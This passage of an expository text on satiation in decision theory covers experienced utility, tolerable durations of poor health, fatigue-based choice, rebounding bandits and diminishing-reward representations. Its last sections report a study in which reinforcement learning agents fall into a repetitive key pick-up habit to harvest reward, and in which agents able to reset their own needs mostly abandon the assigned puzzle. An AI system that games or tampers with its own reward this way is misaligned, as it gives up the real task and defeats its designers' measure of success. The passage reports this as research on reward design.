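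The method still needs a further assumption to give λ. The basic theorem requires only that people can order their moments and identify a neutral one, so the total may be a sum of transformed ratings. The ratings then show that one hour was worse than another, but not by how much. If someone rates two successive hours at 9 and 4, the ratio is 0.44, but if the right transformation is the square root, the values are 3 and 2 and the ratio is 0.67. A fourth condition fixes the scale by requiring that equal increases in the ratings, for equal lengths of time, leave comparisons unchanged.

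*Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find experiences to which the theory applies. The ratings must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and each experience must be independent of any others it might be combined with. Boredom makes the second requirement hard to meet. A second hour in A is rated 5 only because it follows another hour in A, and it would be rated differently after an hour in B. We can add up the ratings of a history that someone has lived through, but we need a model of satiation and recovery to predict the total for a new one.

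Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that experience is the right standard, and they don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. The woman who enjoys her job but wants a life with several jobs could rate every year at 10, and no one could tell from her ratings why she left.

### Long stays in poor health

Discounting can reduce the weight on a future flow of utility but can't change the flow's sign. If every month in some state is worth living through, a longer stay is worth more than a shorter one at any positive discount factor. Discounting alone can't explain why a person would accept the state for a month but not for ten years.

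Such people exist, at least when answering hypothetical questions. In *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) asked health professionals to consider spending a set length of time in a given state of health, and assessed their preferences in two ways, one based on gambles. More of them preferred immediate death when the time was longer or the state was worse. They seemed to have a "maximal endurable time" for a state, beyond which their attitude to living longer in it changed sharply.

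The room with flows of 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6 behaves in this way. If the flows keep falling by 4, the agent wants no more time there after three periods, but the whole stay is worse than no stay only from the seventh period, when the total reaches −14. An observer has to ask about both points, because someone may want a stay to be shorter and still prefer all of it to none.

*Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern again in interviews with 21 Australian adults in 2021. Almost half preferred living in some very poor health state to dying immediately, but also preferred less time in that state to more. They could "soldier on" for a while, with a tipping point that ranged from three months to two years. The sample was too small and deliberately varied to estimate how common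 this pattern is, but the participants' reasons are useful.

One of those reasons, unrelated to satiation, is that most participants valued having a last few weeks to say goodbye and put their affairs in order. Suppose that is worth 20, and every month in the state is worth −2. Three months are then worth 14, six months 8 and a year −4. This person prefers three months to six, and prefers death to a year, although the state never gets harder to bear. Adding the same healthy week to both options, a short stay in the poor state and no stay, would separate the two explanations, because there would be time for goodbyes either way. If the short stay is still better than none, the wish to say goodbye can't be the reason.

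Health economists usually keep duration and quality apart by assumption. In a time trade-off, a respondent says how many years y in full health would be as good as x years in a poorer state q. *The effect of duration and time preference* writes the general model as

H(q)·L(x) = H(full health)·L(y),

where H is the value of the state and L is the value of a length of life. Setting H(full health) to 1 gives H(q) = L(y)/L(x), so someone who has measured L separately can correct for discounting. But the model has no place for a state that gets worse with time. Suppose the flow in q starts at 0.8 of full health and falls by 5 per cent a year, while full health never palls, and δ is 0.95. The correct L then gives H(q) = 0.66 from a question about 10 years and 0.56 from a question about 20. A constant state would give 0.8 both times. That study does ask about both 10 and 20 years and estimates time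 preference separately, which is the right design for finding such a fall.

Changing the order of healthy and unhealthy years can isolate discounting. In a "lead-time" trade-off the healthy years come before the poor state, and in a "lag-time" trade-off they come after it. With ten healthy years and ten years in a state worth half of full health, both tasks value the state at 0.5 if there is no discounting. With a yearly discount factor of δ = 0.95, and no correction for it, the lead-time task gives 0.44 and the lag-time task 0.13, because the healthy years count for less when they come last. Satiation that depends only on time in the state affects both tasks equally if there is no discounting. *Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) compared the tasks online and found lower values with lag time, and a larger gap over 20 years than over 15. This is consistent with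 discounting, though people might also care about the order of good and bad years for its own sake.

All of these answers are predictions about states most respondents have never been in. Peasgood and colleagues' participants struggled to imagine unfamiliar health problems, and Kahneman and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how far others adapt to paralysis. A maximal endurable time is good evidence of what someone now prefers for her future, but much weaker evidence that the state would become unbearable when she expects it to.

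## Whether an agent can plan and learn with such a utility

An agent that gives every room a fixed value and can move freely can simply go to the best room and stay there. Once value depends on the past, each choice also changes what later choices are worth, so the agent may have to look ahead. In the first two-room example, where flows halve, looking one period ahead is enough. An agent that always takes the larger next flow alternates between the rooms, which is its best plan. The same rule works badly for the agent that tires more slowly, with flows that start at 10 in A and 4 in B and fall by a fifth each period. It stays in A for five periods, because even the fifth gives 4.1, more than the 4 available in B, and it averages 6.27 per period. Its best routine, A, A, B, averages 7.33.

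Computer scientists call an agent greedy if it always takes the largest immediate flow of utility. How much utility it loses this way depends on how it tires of a state and how it recovers, and an agent has to know both to do better.

### Overusing the better option

Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, study an agent that tires of an option according to how often it has chosen it. Their opening example is the hero of the film *Groundhog Day*, who has to live the same day over and over in a small town with few amusements. In each period the agent picks one option and gets

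flow = (1 − f·share)·u.

Here u is the option's basic payoff, the share is the fraction of past periods in which the agent chose it, and f is a fatigue factor between 0 and 1. With f = 1, this is the formula that Dolgopolov and colleagues derived from axioms.

Suppose option A has a basic payoff of 10, option B has a basic payoff of 1, and f is 0.9. The greedy agent takes 10 from A in the first period. A's share is then 1, so A gives only 1 from then on. B is still fresh but also gives 1, so the agent has no immediate reason to switch. Its long-run average payoff is 1.

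The best fixed mix is to choose A in six of every eleven periods (about 55 per cent) and B in the other five. A then gives 5.09 per visit and B gives 0.59, for an average of 3.05 per period. The best mix includes B nearly half the time, even though B gives much less, because each visit to A lowers what the agent gets from its other visits to A. If the agent chooses A in a share x of all periods, A contributes 10·x·(1 − 0.9x) to the average. This rises until x reaches about 0.56 and then falls, so an agent that chooses A more often than that gets less from A in total.

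The greedy agent compares (1 − f·x)·u across options. The far-sighted agent should compare (1 − 2f·x)·u, which subtracts an extra f·x·u because one more visit lowers the utility of the other visits to the same option. In the best mix, (1 − 2f·x)·u is 0.18 for both options. When the agent always chooses A, it is −8 for A and 1 for B.

The best mix therefore includes B as soon as the fatigue factor f exceeds 0.45, whereas a greedy agent uses B only when f exceeds 0.9. More fatigue always moves the best mix towards the poorer options. With two options and f = 1, the agent should divide its time equally between them, however much better one is.

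### When steady proportions are best

This mix does not depend on the exact order of visits, because after a long history one more visit barely changes an option's share. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call a plan stationary if the share of each option settles over time. Whether such a plan is best depends on how the agent judges an endless history, whose average to date may keep rising and falling.

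For example, suppose the agent chooses A and B in alternating blocks, each as long as the whole history before it. A's share of the choices then swings between one third and two thirds. With the payoffs above, the average to date swings between a lower limit of about 2.06, at the end of each B block, and an upper limit of about 3.61, at the end of each A block. The best stationary plan settles at 3.05, so it ranks above the alternating plan if plans are compared by their lower limits, but below it if they are compared by their upper limits.

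Under the lower limit, no plan beats the best stationary one. The proof divides the history into stretches that are short compared with what came before, so the shares hardly change within a stretch. To beat the best stationary plan in a stretch, the agent has to choose options with high current flows more often than it did in the past, which lowers those flows. The sum of u·(1 − f·share)² over the options measures how fresh they are, and it falls as the agent gains. It can't fall forever, so the agent can't stay ahead by a fixed margin forever.

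Under the upper limit, an unsteady plan does better than the best stationary plan whenever the stationary plan uses options with different basic payoffs. The agent spends a long time on B, while A's share shrinks, and then turns to A. The upper limit counts only the result at the end of the good stretch on A, and leaves out the poorer stretch on B that the agent needs before it can repeat the cycle. This makes it a poor standard for an agent that has to live through every period.

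But the same plan makes sense if the agent knows when its history will end. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that as the fixed number of periods grows, the best average over them approaches the best upper limit, not the stationary value. Such an agent should therefore save more of the better option for the end instead of keeping steady proportions, even if the end is far off.

They also consider an agent that discounts the future and gradually forgets the past, so that old visits count for less in the shares. If it forgets slowly and its discount factor δ is close enough to 1, no plan can improve on the best stationary one by more than a small amount. This result depends on slow forgetting. If only the last period counted, the agent could alternate between A and B and get 10 and 1 in turn, averaging 5.5 instead of 3.05, because one period in B would make A completely fresh.

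### Finding out how quickly something palls

An agent may also have to learn how quickly it tires, or how quickly someone else does. A music service, for example, doesn't know in advance how soon a listener will tire of a song or want to hear it again. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of K options in each period and sees only that option's reward. In the usual version, each option's average reward stays fixed, but here it falls when the learner chooses the option and rebounds when the learner doesn't.

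Each option has a satiation level s, which is 0 until the learner first chooses it. Under Baucells and Sarin's rule, each choice adds one unit to s, and a share κ of the total carries over to the next period. There is also some random noise. The reward is b − β·s, where b is the reward from a fresh option and β is the strength of satiation's effect. With b = 10, β = 5, κ = 0.5 and no noise, repeated choices give 10, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.63, and the reward approaches 5. After a long run of choices, skipping the option for one period brings the reward back to 7.5, and skipping it for two brings it back to 8.75.

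To plan ahead, the learner needs to know how far satiation had lowered each option's reward the last time it chose that option (x) and how many periods ago that was (n). It can then expect the next reward from that option to fall short of b by κⁿ·(x + β). This record is small, but the number of values it can take grows exponentially with the number of periods, even without noise, so finding the best plan is slow. In an example with five options and 30 periods, the exact solution took 1,610 seconds. Planning over a shorter window, carrying out that plan and then planning again took at most 2 seconds for every window of up to 15 periods, and earned a similar total reward.

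Greedy choice is optimal in the special case where all the options have the same b, β and κ and there is no noise. The greedy learner then tries each option once and keeps repeating them in the same order. The option that gives the most at each step is always the one it has left alone longest, and repeating the same order keeps visits to each option as far apart as possible. The learner doesn't need to know β or κ.

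Greedy choice can stop being optimal when the options differ slightly. Suppose there are three periods, β is 1 and κ is 0.5 for both options, and the first option gives 10 when fresh and the second gives 10.75. The greedy learner takes the second option twice, for 10.75 and 10.25. Either option then gives 10, for a total of 31. Choosing the second, the first and then the second again gives 10.75, 10 and 10.5, or 31.25. The total is higher because accepting a slightly lower reward in the middle period lets the second option partly recover.

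When the learner doesn't know b, β and κ, Leqi and colleagues have it explore first, then estimate them, and then plan. It chooses each option many times in a row. The first reward reveals b, since there is no satiation yet. After that, the learner records how far each reward falls short of the first. In the example with b = 10, these shortfalls are 0, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.38, and each is half the one before plus 2.5. In general,

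next shortfall = κ·(present shortfall) + β·κ + noise.

Fitting a straight line by ordinary least squares gives κ as the slope and β·κ as the intercept. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives β, which is 5 here. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of repetitions. The visits have to be evenly spaced because the slope and intercept depend on the gap between visits.

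Over T periods, the learner spends roughly T^(2/3) of them exploring, or about 100 out of 1,000. It then uses its estimates to plan w periods at a time. Leqi and colleagues prove that its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with a planner that knows the true numbers, grows no faster than

K^(1/2)·T^(2/3)·log T,

up to a constant, provided that T is large enough and w is at most T^(2/3). The loss per period therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Apart from the logarithm, making the horizon eight times as long halves it.

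This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison planner starts each window of w periods with whatever satiation the learner has left behind. If the learner has played a listener's favourite song until she is sick of it, the planner has to start from there too, so the regret in later windows doesn't include the loss this causes. The main version of the algorithm also explores by playing each song many times in a row, which a bored listener would like least, although the learner could play the songs in rotation instead. The model also assumes that people tire of each option separately, although, as the paper notes, someone who is sick of pizza from one restaurant would probably avoid pizza at another.

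### Predicting rewards that shrink with every visit

Planning also requires calculating what a policy is worth. With Markov rewards, a learning program can do this with the successor representation, which *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) defines as the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. For example, an agent that starts in A, always alternates between the rooms and has δ = 0.9 makes 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B. If each period in A gives 10 and each in B gives 6, the policy is worth 10·5.26 + 6·4.74 ≈ 81.

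Keeping the visits separate from the rewards lets the agent put new rewards into the same sum if the rewards change. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes two limits: the method assumes a finite set of states, and the predicted visits depend on the policy.

A third limit arises when rewards diminish. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, let the reward at a state s be

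λᴺ·r(s),

where r(s) is the reward on the first visit and N is the number of visits so far. This λ differs slightly from the satiation factor in the two rooms. It applies to every visit, however long ago the last one was, so a state never recovers.

The expected number of visits no longer determines a policy's value. Suppose r is 10, λ is 0.5 and there is no discounting. One certain visit is worth 10. An even chance of two visits or none also averages one visit, but it is worth only half of 10 + 5, or 7.5.

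The usual step-by-step calculation fails too. It sets the value of the present state equal to the reward now plus δ times the expected value of the next state. But visiting A halves the value of later visits to A without changing the value of later visits to B, and a single number for the value of the future doesn't show how much of it comes from A. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that no such equation can work with only the value and the immediate reward.

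Their solution is to keep a separate number for each state the agent might visit. Let Φ(s, s′) be the expected discounted visits to s′ starting from s, with each further visit counting λ times as much as the one before. Then

Φ(s, s′) = 1 + δ·λ·E[Φ(next, s′)] if s′ is the present state s,

Φ(s, s′) = δ·E[Φ(next, s′)] if it is any other state,

where "next" is the state the agent enters in the next period and E is the expected value under its policy. They call Φ the λ representation. Adding up Φ(s, s′)·r(s′) over all states s′ gives the value of the policy from s. If λ = 1, the recursion reduces to the ordinary successor representation. If λ = 0, only the first visit to each state counts.

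For an agent that stays in A forever, the first line gives Φ = 1 + δλΦ, so staying is worth 10/(1 − δλ), as it was for the bored agent earlier. If the alternating agent starts in A with δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, Φ is 1.68 for A and 1.51 for B. Its policy is worth about 26 instead of 81 because the rooms no longer recover between visits.

The reward also becomes Markov again if the state description includes how many times the agent has visited each state. But with a hundred states and up to ten visits to each, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of counts, whereas Φ has only 10,000 entries. An agent that has already made some visits can use the same Φ, multiplying each entry by the reward left at that state instead of the original reward. This saving applies to evaluating a policy that chooses actions by location alone. The best policy will often depend on how much reward is left at each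 state, and Φ doesn't remove the need to keep track of that.

In one experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues gave an agent four policies, each for reaching a reward in one of four connected rooms. The agent then had to collect rewards from three places, where each visit halved the remaining reward (λ = 0.5). It used Φ to compare the policies and choose its moves. When it assumed that λ was 1, it stayed too long at rewarding places, and when it assumed that λ was 0, it left too early. Moskovitz and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee that weakens as the assumed λ moves away from the true one. They assume the agent already knows λ from experience, so the experiment shows why a correct estimate matters but not how the agent could get one.

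### Needs that fill up again

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether satiation helps an agent learn another task, which none of the models above does. It added satiation to the rewards of agents learning to solve small grid puzzles. In the main puzzle, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need was a number from 0 to 1 that started at 0.5, grew a little at every step and fell when the matching event occurred. The agent could observe all three needs, so they added a small memory to the state.

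The agent's total drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, which starts at 3·0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the satiation reward was the amount by which the drive fell. If the drive rose because the needs were growing, the reward was negative. Over a whole attempt, the rises and falls cancel and leave

total satiation reward = drive at the start − drive at the end.

This can't exceed 0.75. The agent received a separate reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, which was larger the sooner it got there.

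Metoyer predicted in writing, before most of the training, that needs that refill would create a sense of urgency and so speed up learning. The results did not support this. Agents with refilling needs first solved the puzzle after a median of 311,832 training steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs did not refill (p = 0.708). A third group, whose needs refilled more slowly, was the fastest, at 221,640 steps. Successful attempts took about 20 steps in both main groups. These results give no reason to think that refilling helps learning, though they don't show that it slows learning either. Metoyer's interpretation is that the agents learned quickly because they were rewarded for getting the key and opening the door, whether or not the needs came back.

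Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. Another of these concerned agents that kept dropping the key and picking it up again, since each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer predicted that this habit would appear in 12 of 20 training runs on a second puzzle when needs grew fastest, but by the end of training it appeared in none. A related hypothesis was that agents fell into the habit because they hadn't yet found the goal. If so, starting them near the goal early in training should have made it less common, but 10 of 20 runs still ended with the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without the change.

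In the first puzzle, runs ended with the key habit more often when the needs grew faster. None of the 20 runs did when each need grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The habit kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and in the runs Metoyer examined most closely, the total satiation reward was well below zero.

The habit also depended on whether the algorithm rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience. When Metoyer turned this rescaling off, all 40 runs at the two slower growth rates solved the puzzle and none developed the habit. With rescaling still off, Metoyer replaced satiation with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, which the agent could collect without limit. All 20 of these runs developed the habit, with about 297 pick-ups per attempt. In this comparison, satiation did hold the agent back from repeating itself.

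Metoyer also gave some agents an easy way to alter their own reward by resetting their needs directly. Most of them failed to learn the puzzles, although agents without this option usually succeeded. An agent that never solves the puzzle can get a reward of at most 0.75, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some plan that solved it earned more, so the agents that failed had not learned what was best by their own reward. With a large enough reward penalty for each reset, agents solved the puzzles again.

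Metoyer concludes that a limit on the reward removes the incentive to abandon a task but doesn't stop a learning program from abandoning it. The study covers only two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, and Metoyer checked the layouts after the experiments. But it still shows that knowing the best plan under a satiating utility isn't enough to predict what a program trained on that utility will learn to do.

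### Restraint or redirection

Satiation limits how much the agent with fatigue of 0.9 does of any one thing, but not how much it does altogether. If it can choose only between A, with a basic payoff of 10, and an empty corridor that gives nothing, its best plan is to choose A about 56 per cent of the time and rest otherwise, for an average of 2.78. It rests only because A will be better when it returns. If it can also choose B, with a basic payoff of 1, it chooses B during every pause from A and never rests. If the second option were as good as A, the agent would divide its time equally between the two and average 5.5.

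The effect of satiation also depends on whether a state's utility recovers. If every visit to A permanently halves what the next one gives, all future visits together are worth less than 20. If each visit also subtracts 1, the agent visits four times and then stops for good, because a fifth visit would give only 0.63. If A recovered fully between visits, the agent would keep returning for 10, less the same 1, as long as it lived. Similarly, once Metoyer's agents have relieved a need that doesn't refill, they have nothing more to gain from it, while a need that refills keeps reducing their reward until they act again. Satiation therefore restrains an agent most when utility doesn't recover and there is little else worth doing. When utility recovers quickly or there are many alternatives, satiation mostly changes what the agent does next.
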